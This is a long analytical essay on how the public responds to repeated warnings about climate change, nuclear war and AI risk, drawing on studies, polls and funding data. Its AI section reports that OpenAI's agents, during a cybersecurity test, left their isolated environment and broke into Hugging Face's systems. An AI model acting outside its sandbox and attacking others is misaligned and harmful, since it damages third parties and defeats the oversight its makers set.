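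She recommended showing people concrete simulations of what warming would do to places they know. Dutt and Gonzalez tried a similar approach, having people control the amount of carbon dioxide in a simulated atmosphere. Afterwards, these people were less inclined to put off action than people who had not used the simulation.

A second experiment, in Dutt and Gonzalez's *Why Do We Want to Delay Actions on Climate Change?* (2010), tested the gap directly. Participants chose between paying a carbon tax now and waiting, which risked a larger tax later. One group read how large the later tax would be, how likely it was and when it would come. The other group learned this by pressing unlabelled buttons. The researchers made the later tax either likely or unlikely, and either early or late.

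People who learned from the buttons chose to wait more often. Both groups waited more when the later tax was unlikely, and this effect was larger in the group that had used the buttons. Whether the tax would come early or late made no difference in either group. This is surprising because the remoteness of the harm is a standard explanation for inaction on climate change, and is Weber's own. But the participants only imagined a tax decades away during a short laboratory session, which is very different from living through those decades.

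Experience of the real climate is also a worse guide to risk than pressing the buttons was. The odds behind a button stay the same, so more presses give a better estimate. With warming, the odds of extreme heat rise every decade, and someone who remembered the past 30 summers perfectly would still underestimate the odds for the next one. The same problem affects anyone who judges AI by its record so far, because the systems the warnings describe are more capable than those of past years.

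### Does extreme weather change minds?

If concern stayed low because people had not experienced climate change themselves, worse weather should now be raising it. Two-thirds of American registered voters told Change Research in March 2026 that they had been through at least one extreme weather event in the past year. This is weak evidence that extreme weather raises concern, because people who already worry about the climate may be more likely to call a hot week extreme. The better studies therefore use weather records instead of asking people what they remember.

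In a 2016 article, David Konisky, Llewelyn Hughes and Charles Kaylor matched American opinion surveys to official records of storms, floods and heat. People who lived near more extreme weather were somewhat more concerned about climate change, but only if the weather was recent. In 2019 Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on experience and climate opinion. They found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect, and warned that the papers were hard to compare because their measures and methods differed so much.

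One of the clearest effects appears in votes. A 2020 study by Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger compared Californian neighbourhoods before and after wildfires. Support for costly environmental ballot measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within 5 kilometres of a recent fire. The effect was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres, and in strongly Republican areas at any distance.

Experiencing an event raises concern about a danger only if people connect the two, and the Californian results suggest that many do so only if they were already inclined to. A resident who already believes that warming makes fires worse can take a fire as proof, while her neighbour blames poor forest management or a faulty power line. People would have similar room to disagree about an AI accident, which one person could see as a system escaping human control and another as a company's carelessness.

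### Is worry limited?

Weber also warned that raising concern about warming might reduce concern about other risks. If people have a finite pool of worry, a new crisis should make them worry less about the climate.

The recession that began in 2007 seemed to support the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In a 2012 article, Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal attributed much of the decline in concern about climate change in these years to the state of the economy. But a recession could lower concern for another reason, since people afraid of losing their jobs have a motive to play down a problem whose solution looks expensive.

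The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test because it frightened people everywhere within a few weeks. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern had diminished, and respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus. Because the same people answered both surveys, a change in who responded can't have hidden a decline.

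Attention to climate change did fall during the pandemic. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that people wrote less about it on Twitter as the pandemic worsened. American newspaper coverage reached its pandemic low in June 2020, the same month that the British respondents reported undiminished concern.

In a 2023 article, Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues used surveys and social media data from the pandemic to test worry and attention separately. People who became more worried about COVID-19 did not become less worried about the climate, but attention did shift from warming to the virus, as the hypothesis predicts. They therefore proposed a finite pool of attention in place of the finite pool of worry, which Weber's own earlier work had helped to popularise.

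Gallup's wider figures also show that the total amount of worry can change. Across 16 national issues, the average share of Americans who worried a great deal was 38% in March 2020, 46% in 2025 and 43% in 2026, according to Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026). The low 2020 figure is weak evidence that the virus, which was not on the list, drew worry away from other issues. Worry about the climate was at a record high that month, and the interviews took place at the very start of the American outbreak, too early to show the pandemic's full effect.

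Polls may be a poor way to detect a limit on worry, because a respondent can say that she worries a great deal about all 16 issues. Weber meant worry as a feeling, and a person probably can't feel afraid of many things at once. Asking people at random moments of the day what is troubling them would test that better than an annual survey.

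## Nuclear war: waves of activism and the departure of a main funder

Global warming has begun to do the damage that scientists warned of, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945. People have warned ever since that it could happen again. Interest in nuclear war rose and fell three times over those 81 years, whereas it should have sunk steadily if repetition alone wore attention down.

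### Three waves

Scientists started the first wave. In 1946, physicists who had supported the bombing of Japan joined the few who had opposed it to form the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which hoped to "arouse the American people" to the danger, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Long March*. By the early 1950s the committee was inactive, although the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949.

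Fallout from weapons tests set off the second wave. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Boyer (1984) describes how American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was appearing in wheat and milk. That year, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, and 77% wanted to extend a temporary halt in testing.

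New organisations grew quickly. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in 1957 and drew thousands to a rally in New York in 1960. Women Strike for Peace started in 1961 and soon brought out 50,000 women in sixty cities. In Britain, annual marches linked to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

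In September 1963 the Senate ratified a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, and American interest in nuclear weapons fell sharply. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles on the subject. The share of Americans naming war as the most urgent problem fell to 16% by 1965. In 1969, when Gallup asked for the two or three most important problems, only 2% mentioned nuclear war. Allowing more than one answer should, if anything, have raised that figure.

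The third wave began in the late 1970s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal, the nuclear freeze, led to the largest peace movement in American history. Up to a million people rallied for it in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved it in most of the states that held a referendum. The campaign lost momentum after President Reagan's re-election in 1984. His 1987 treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, which eliminated a class of missiles, made a freeze seem less urgent.

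Beliefs about nuclear war were much steadier than activism. Surveys from the first four decades after Hiroshima show only small changes in what ordinary Americans believed. Pollsters asked about the subject more often when magazines were also writing about it, so beliefs are harder to trace in years with less coverage.

### Boyer's explanation of the quiet years

Boyer asked why Americans paid so little attention to nuclear weapons between 1963 and the late 1970s. The state of the arsenals does not explain this. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the 1963 test ban treaty than in the five years before it, and engineers learned to fit up to sixteen separately aimed warheads on one missile.

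Boyer considered two popular explanations for why antinuclear activism stopped and found both incomplete. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had proposed "psychic numbing", in which people deaden their feelings about a prospect too terrible to face. Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and the companies that built the weapons. Boyer objected that both conditions also existed around 1960, when activism flourished, so they can't explain why it ended a few years later.

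His own explanation has five parts. They took hold at different times, which allows a rough test of which could have started the decline.

| Boyer's reason | When it took hold | Could it have started the decline in 1963–64? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties and better relations made war seem less likely | 1963 | Yes |
| The danger became harder to see | 1963, when American and Soviet tests went underground | Yes |
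| Enthusiasm for nuclear power gave the atom a kinder image | Mid-1960s | Probably not |
| Deterrence theory reassured people, and the experts' jargon shut them out | Mostly later in the 1960s | Probably not |
| The Vietnam War and the New Left drew activists away | Mostly from 1965, though some students switched in autumn 1963 | Only in part |

Deterrence theory held that neither side would attack because the other could destroy it in return. On this view, a large arsenal could keep the peace, and disarmament was less pressing. Strategists had worked out the theory by the 1950s, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did not give its best-known public statement until 1967.

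The timing suggests that reduced tension and the end of visible fallout were the initial causes. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had already noticed the change of mood and attributed it to the test ban, calm over Cuba and signs of warmer relations with Moscow. The big American escalation in Vietnam came thirteen months later.

Once the Vietnam War had escalated, it probably kept attention off nuclear weapons. In the 1969 poll, 63% named Vietnam. The war competed for attention even within SANE, an organisation founded to oppose nuclear weapons. Boyer found minutes of a July 1966 board meeting in which disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. The directors still believed nuclear weapons were a danger, but thought they could make no major progress on the issue until the war ended.

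Some of the decline was a reasonable response to success. Fallout was the part of the nuclear danger already reaching Americans, and the treaty greatly reduced it. Mothers who had marched because of strontium-90 in their children's milk had got most of what they wanted. Boyer accepts that people also had some reason to be less afraid of war itself, because that fear depends on how likely leaders are to use the weapons as well as on how many they have.

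The evidence for boredom is weaker. Boyer quotes the financier Bernard Baruch, who warned that time "habituates us to existing conditions", but Baruch was speaking in 1946, before the two largest waves. Most of Boyer's other evidence comes from journalists and activists describing the public's mood. When the power failed across the American Northeast in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun, which suggests that people still expected nuclear war even though they had stopped discussing it.

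Years without a nuclear war may have reassured others. In 1968 Business Week found living with the bomb "less frightening than it once seemed". Students for a Democratic Society, the main campus organisation of the New Left, assumed in its 1963 manifesto that the government's managers understood how irrational a nuclear war would be and would avoid one. The manifesto followed the near miss of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and its confidence resembles the reassurance that Dillon and Tinsley found when people saw a near miss as a disaster avoided. Boyer reports hardly anyone who dismissed the warnings because earlier ones had not come true, perhaps because few campaigners had said when the war would come.

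Better relations with Moscow can't explain every decline. The first wave of activism faded while the Cold War was getting worse. The second decline came later outside the United States. About 200,000 people in thirteen countries joined the Easter marches of 1962, and half a million in twenty countries marched in 1964, after the test ban. Peace Magazine dates the wider decline to the mid-1960s and attributes it partly to some activists' exhaustion after ten years of campaigning, a cause Boyer barely discusses.

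### What brought attention back

Both later waves of activism arose without another nuclear attack. The second still followed a visible event, because fallout had sickened people and reached food in American shops. Peace Magazine attributes the third to contamination from nuclear power plants, the return of the Cold War and the end of the Vietnam War. The contamination and the renewed Cold War gave people new reasons for fear, and the end of the Vietnam War freed peace groups to work on the bomb again.

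The size of the freeze movement is evidence against the idea that repeated warnings make the public permanently indifferent. But the public had changed since the earlier warnings. A 20-year-old who marched in 1982 had been a baby during the Cuban missile crisis and had heard none of the warnings of the fallout years. The figures don't separate newcomers from people whose earlier interest had returned. Gallagher's flood insurance data leave a similar uncertainty about newcomers.

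The message had also changed. Forsberg wrote her proposal so that people could support it without learning nuclear strategists' jargon, which fits Boyer's view that jargon had kept people out. A simple demand may also have helped those who had turned away because they saw nothing to do. The message, the level of danger and the competing causes all changed within a few years, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

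A vivid warning can also raise concern without any event, at least briefly. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the students were more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards. Boyer doubted that this would last, comparing the students to drivers who slow down after passing a terrible accident and speed up again a few miles later.

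### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is one warning that has continued through all these waves in nearly the same form. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the American bomb project founded in 1945, introduced the clock in 1947. The closer its hands are to midnight, the closer the world is supposed to be to catastrophe. A panel of experts, the Science and Security Board, sets the time each year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

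The Doomsday Clock's setting is a collective judgement without a probability or a date, so it can't strictly be a false alarm, though a lifelong reader may feel there have been dozens.

| Year of setting | Time to midnight | Public attention to nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Low, between the first two waves |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | High |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | About to fall sharply |
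| 1984 | 3 minutes | High, shortly after the peak of the freeze |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | Low |
| 2023 and 2024 | 90 seconds | No movement on the scale of the freeze |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | The same |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | The same |

From 1960 to 1991 the Doomsday Clock and public attention moved roughly together, probably because both responded to the same events. In 1963 the *Bulletin*'s own experts moved the hands back by five minutes, which supports the charitable view of the public's loss of interest, since the experts also thought the danger had fallen. In 1953 experts were alarmed but there was no comparable mass movement, and the same is true now.

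The Doomsday Clock has become a less informative warning as it approaches midnight. Its hands moved seven minutes in 1991 but only four seconds in January 2026. The *Bulletin* has switched from counting minutes to seconds, as the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) notes, and it has little choice if it wants to keep reporting that things are getting worse without reaching midnight. The board also considers climate change, biotechnology and AI. Its 2026 statement cites the expiry of a nuclear treaty alongside record levels of carbon dioxide and the possibility of synthetic "mirror" bacteria, so readers can't tell from the time alone whether nuclear war has become more likely.

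The Doomsday Clock announcement reliably makes news. The Verge covered it in 2024 even though the hands had not moved. Coverage on the day doesn't show that people thought about nuclear war a week later, let alone that they changed their minds. The Clock is famous, but people may recognise it and still ignore its warning, as they do with alerts they dismiss without reading. A better test would compare searches and coverage after years when the hands moved with those after years when they didn't, and check whether moves of similar size get a weaker response over time.

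The *Bulletin* itself said in 2024 that being 90 seconds from midnight "must not engender complacency", and in 2026 it complained that the major powers had done the opposite of heeding the previous year's warning. But that complaint is about governments, whose leaders may ignore the Clock because of power and rivalry, regardless of how often they have heard it.

### The largest funder

Between waves of protest, research groups and small campaigning organisations keep working on nuclear weapons, and they depend heavily on a few foundations. One of the largest was the MacArthur Foundation in Chicago. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation provided $460 million for nuclear security over three decades and then another $100 million between 2015 and 2020. In *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, it said it had decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field. It announced the decision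 in February 2021 and provided a final $30 million to support the field until 2023.

Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field's funding range from about a third to almost half. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used data from an association of peace and security funders to estimate private giving at $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million (32%). MacArthur's own estimate was around 45%. An online post, *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, says that MacArthur's departure cut annual funding from $50 million to $30 million (40%).

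The estimates differ partly because giving varies from year to year. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists totals of $83.7 million for 2018, $49.8 million for 2019, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. The latest figure may have been incomplete, and one large grant can distort a single year. Still, giving seems to have been falling before MacArthur decided to leave. The Hewlett Foundation had already made the last grants of its seven-year nuclear programme in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

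### What the evaluation found

MacArthur's last large nuclear programme was a "Big Bet", its name for a time-limited programme that aims at a major change. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur wanted nuclear treaties and norms to be stronger and more stable by 2025, and governments to negotiate an agreement on the materials by 2030.

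The MacArthur Foundation hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to judge its progress. *Nuclear Challenges* (2020) covers 228 grants to 88 organisations and finds that the grantees did much of what the foundation wanted in the short term. They developed policies that reached senior officials, and they kept unofficial talks between rival countries going. They also contributed to some decisions, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and American research into running submarines on less-enriched uranium.

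Meanwhile, the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran, a treaty banning medium-range missiles and another allowing observation flights. ORS Impact concluded that the system was considerably weaker than when the programme began. It saw no "clear line of sight" from the grantees' work to the 2025 goal unless outside conditions improved and MacArthur changed its strategy.

ORS Impact classed progress as palliative if it slowed a decline, stabilising if it kept things from getting worse and transformative if it made them better. Most of the gains in protecting treaties and norms were palliative. Such gains, like successful prevention, are hard to reward because nobody sees the harm they averted. A funder that wants proof is likely to prefer transformative goals, which are the most likely to fail when governments turn hostile.

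Vaguer goals have the opposite weakness. James McKeon, who works on nuclear grants at Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large foundation, told Axios (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025) that every day without the use of a nuclear weapon could count as a success. Even a useless programme would have met that standard, and McKeon added that Carnegie wanted to be more specific.

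### Fatigue, doubt or a change of strategy

The MacArthur Foundation's official reason for leaving, given in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, was that it saw no clear way to reach the programme's goals within the time it had set. This doubt was limited to those goals, and in its summary of the evaluation the foundation warned that applying the findings to the wider nuclear field would be a misuse of the report. It also made 52 more nuclear grants after deciding to leave, which suggests it still saw some value in such grants.

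Doubt about the goals doesn't explain why MacArthur left the field altogether. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* calls it "puzzling" that the board did not choose goals it could reach. The conditions that had hindered the grantees were also changing. ORS Impact finished collecting evidence in June 2020, seven months before President Biden took office. In *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*, MacArthur welcomed the steadier approach it expected from him. ORS Impact had feared that the United States and Russia might not renew New START, the treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, but they extended it in February 2021, the month MacArthur announced its departure.

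A change of strategy at the MacArthur Foundation fits the evidence better. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that all four Big Bets launched under the foundation's previous president had closed or were due to wind down, including those on Nigeria, criminal justice and the climate. That president left in 2019, and the director of the nuclear programme left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear funder. When the board considered the programme's future, the foundation had a new president with his own priorities and had lost the person best placed to argue for a different nuclear strategy.

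The time limit explains why the Big Bet ended, but MacArthur had funded nuclear work for three decades before it and could have resumed that funding. The head of one grantee organisation thought that the board's knowledge of nuclear issues had waned along with the public's interest since the Cold War. If so, fading attention contributed to MacArthur's departure. But attention can fade because board members change or other issues compete for it, without anyone tiring of warnings, and a foundation that had tired of them would be unlikely to say so publicly.

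The evidence therefore suggests a change of strategy, prompted by doubt about the programme's goals. It does not rule out fatigue, since doing so would require private accounts of the board's discussions. The case should make other fields wary of inferring donors' feelings from their departures, because a grantee sees only that the money has stopped, and the warnings may have had little to do with it.

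### Who replaced the money

John Tierney, who led the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote to its supporters "with considerable urgency" after the news of MacArthur's departure. He said the Center had worked with MacArthur for more than two decades (Tierney, 2021, *‘A big blow’*). Toma found that several grantees had few other major funders, and she predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Her report received a grant from a philanthropic fund and argues for more nuclear funding, so she made the prediction as an advocate as well as an expert.

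Toma expected a funding gap of about $5 million a year once MacArthur's final grants ended, rather than $15 million, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing catastrophic risks, planned to give about $10 million a year to nuclear work. But MacArthur had given large, flexible grants over several years, which let organisations keep experienced staff. A new donor with different priorities might not support the same people.

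In April 2025 Carnegie announced a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Together they pledged up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). That is up to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Some of it may not be new money, because Carnegie was already one of the field's largest funders. The members also make grants outside the consortium, so its budget doesn't show how much of the gap MacArthur left remains.

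The consortium made its first awards in January 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists twelve projects that share $5.44 million, chosen from nearly 500 applications. The number of applications suggests that many more people want to work on nuclear dangers than the consortium can support, although a worldwide open call also attracts applicants who never relied on MacArthur.

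Several of the winning projects address newer forms of the danger, including three on nuclear weapons or conflict in space and others on China's arsenal and emerging technologies. Donors may find a new angle easier to fund than an old warning, much as the students in the app-store experiment kept obeying alerts for longer when the alerts changed. Donors also have strategic reasons to fund this work, since China has been building more warheads and New START expired in February 2026 with no successor.

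MacArthur left nuclear grantmaking on schedule even though Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made what Toma calls the first credible nuclear threats by a superpower in decades. The foundation had announced its exit a year earlier, and at the time of the invasion it still had almost two years of nuclear grantmaking left in which to reconsider.

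## Public and media attention to AI risk, 2014 to 2026

Nuclear campaigners could point to Hiroshima and radioactive milk. People who warned that AI might escape human control had no comparable example until July 2026, when software agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers during a test. Two months later, one researcher's warning reached far more people than earlier warnings like it. But the share of Americans who expected harm from AI barely changed, and voters still considered AI much less important than prices and health care.

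### Warnings from 2014 to 2025

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and that people might be unable to stop it. The book reached 17th on The New York Times' list of best-selling science books that August, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that for years afterwards the argument circulated mainly among AI researchers and in the forums of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

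ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and two open letters followed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed it. That month Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks.

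*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the May statement. But few people seem to have looked into the subject for themselves. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both letters and the British government's AI summit that autumn. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

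These search figures are weaker evidence of low public interest than they appear. Google gives the busiest point on a chart a score of 100 and scales everything else to it, so "close to zero" may only mean that a later peak was much higher. People who read about the May statement might have searched for other terms, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" or "AI letter".

In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) built a broader index from monthly American searches for 20 AI terms from 2014 to 2023. Most of the variation reflected general interest in AI, but a smaller part reflected a late surge in searches about both generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) and how to govern it. The index can't show whether the warnings caused the interest in governance, and it ends before most of the later warnings.

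Three more warnings came in 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April, described AI systems taking over AI research and improving very quickly. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. In October the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it.

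The table sets these beside the main warnings of the following year, with one measure of the response to each.

| Date | Warning | A measure of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | 17th on a list of best-selling science books |
| March 2023 | Letter asking for a six-month pause | More than 30,000 signatures |
| May 2023 | Statement on the risk of extinction | 70% of voters agreed when asked |
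| May 2024 | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | 6.1 million views |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | New York Times bestseller |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | More than 100,000 signatures |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | Letter from employees of AI companies | More than 1,100 signatures |
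| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | More than 100 million views within days |

Most of these measures can't be compared. Anyone could sign the pause letter in a minute, whereas the July 2026 letter was open only to people whose employers it concerned, so its 1,100 signatures may represent more conviction than the pause letter's 30,000. The three resignation posts come closest to being comparable over time, because they contain similar claims and appeared on the same website.

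### The break-in and the warnings that followed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, on July 11–13, 2026, according to OpenAI's incident report. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

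This was a visible event in the sense used here, because AI systems had acted outside the limits their makers set. But it was far smaller than the disaster the warnings describe, and most people had probably never heard of the technology company it harmed.

After news of the escape, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. In September Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on alignment (how to make AI systems act as intended), publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Two more of the company's safety researchers backed Coxon's account.

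Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. According to Lichtenberg, none of the earlier resignations or letters had drawn such a fast response from both parties.

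A few days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress. By September 20, 69% of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That is a high figure for a story about technology policy, although people may overstate how much they follow the news.

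### Why Coxon's post reached so many people

Views of the resignation posts do not fit a steady decline in attention as warnings repeated. Sharma's post got fewer views than Leike's, but Coxon's got at least a hundred times as many as Sharma's. Even the drop from Leike's to Sharma's is doubtful, because Sharma's figure covers only two days and Leike's may have built up over a longer period.

Views also overstate attention. X (formerly Twitter) can count the same user more than once, and it counts people who scroll past without reading. Lichtenberg at one point writes of 100 million accounts, but fewer people than that must have seen the post, and even fewer must have thought about it. Still, no plausible correction would remove a hundredfold difference.

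The break-in is one possible reason for the difference. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" five months before it, and Coxon wrote two months after it. The timing is consistent with a false-alarm effect that the break-in reversed, but several other explanations fit equally well.

Lichtenberg prefers an explanation based on data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Several polling series found that American opinion turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of that year. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. People who are angry about their electricity bills have no particular reason to fear extinction, but they may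 be readier to share bad news about the companies responsible.

Chance could also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it, so others hear it more. True claims can set off a cascade as easily as false ones. The trigger may be trivial, such as which large account shares a post first. If so, another resignation in the same week might have got a million views, and the next one may too. Three posts are far too few to show whether the appetite for warnings is growing or one post was lucky.

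The effect of the supporting statements is easier to identify. When one employee resigns in alarm, readers may wonder whether he is mistaken or has a grudge. That is harder to believe when colleagues who still work there say he is right. Coxon's warning therefore gave readers information that Leike's and Sharma's had not, even though the argument was familiar.

### Polls before and after the break-in

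A new event could change both how many people believe AI is dangerous and how many notice the next warning. The best comparison comes from a question that a pollster asked in the same words before and after July.

In March 2026, 55% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). In late September, after the break-in, Coxon's resignation and the executives' appeals, the figure was 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By a rough calculation that allows for sampling error in both polls, the true change since March was probably between a seven-point fall and a three-point rise, so a large increase in the share of people who expect harm is unlikely.

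| Question | Before 2026 | 2026, before the break-in | 2026, after the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March | 53% in September |
| AI could endanger humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | About the same in August 2025 as in October 2026 | | 62% of voters in October |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | | Below 39% from March | 36% in August, 39% in September |
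| AI does more harm than good (Gallup and Bentley University) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in May | |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 | 52% in June | |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News, voters) | 56% in 2023, 63% in 2025 | | |

The Reuters/Ipsos question about humankind's future most closely matches the subject of the warnings, and the answers to it also barely changed. In October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could endanger humankind's future, about the same as fourteen months earlier. In response to a similar question in May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilization (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). The wording differed and the later poll covered voters rather than all adults, so the near-identical figures are partly a coincidence. Still, more than three years of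 warnings do not seem to have weakened this belief, and the break-in does not seem to have strengthened it much.

The share who call AI's effect on society negative rose from 36% to 39%, but the rise may be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about three points, which makes the margin on the difference about four. Both polls came after the July break-in, so comparing them can't show its immediate effect. The period they cover does include the resignations and appeals of September. The September figure was still the highest since the question was first asked in March.

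YouGov found a clearer increase in concern. In its September results, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov and Quinnipiac could both be right, because someone who already expected more harm than good can go from mildly to very worried without changing their answer to Quinnipiac's question. The incidents may have made worried people more worried while persuading few others.

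Polls that ask similar questions can give very different results for reasons unrelated to events. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five recent American surveys that recruited people at random, and excludes surveys whose panels anyone can join. To show how open panels can mislead, he cites one poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%.

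All five surveys found more negative than positive views, but the negative share depended on the answers offered. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and a majority expected more harm than good. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but nearly half of those were only "somewhat" concerned.

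In May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to YouGov (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that in September 64% told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that it was developing too fast. The difference is much more likely to come from the pollsters recruiting people in different ways than from the break-in having calmed people down, so the two polls are weak evidence of a trend.

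### Concern rose before July

Most of the recent growth in concern came before the incidents. Pew's largest recorded jump, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, coincided with the spread of ChatGPT and the two open letters. Quinnipiac's figure rose 11 points in the year before March 2026. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years overall and 13 points among voters under 30.

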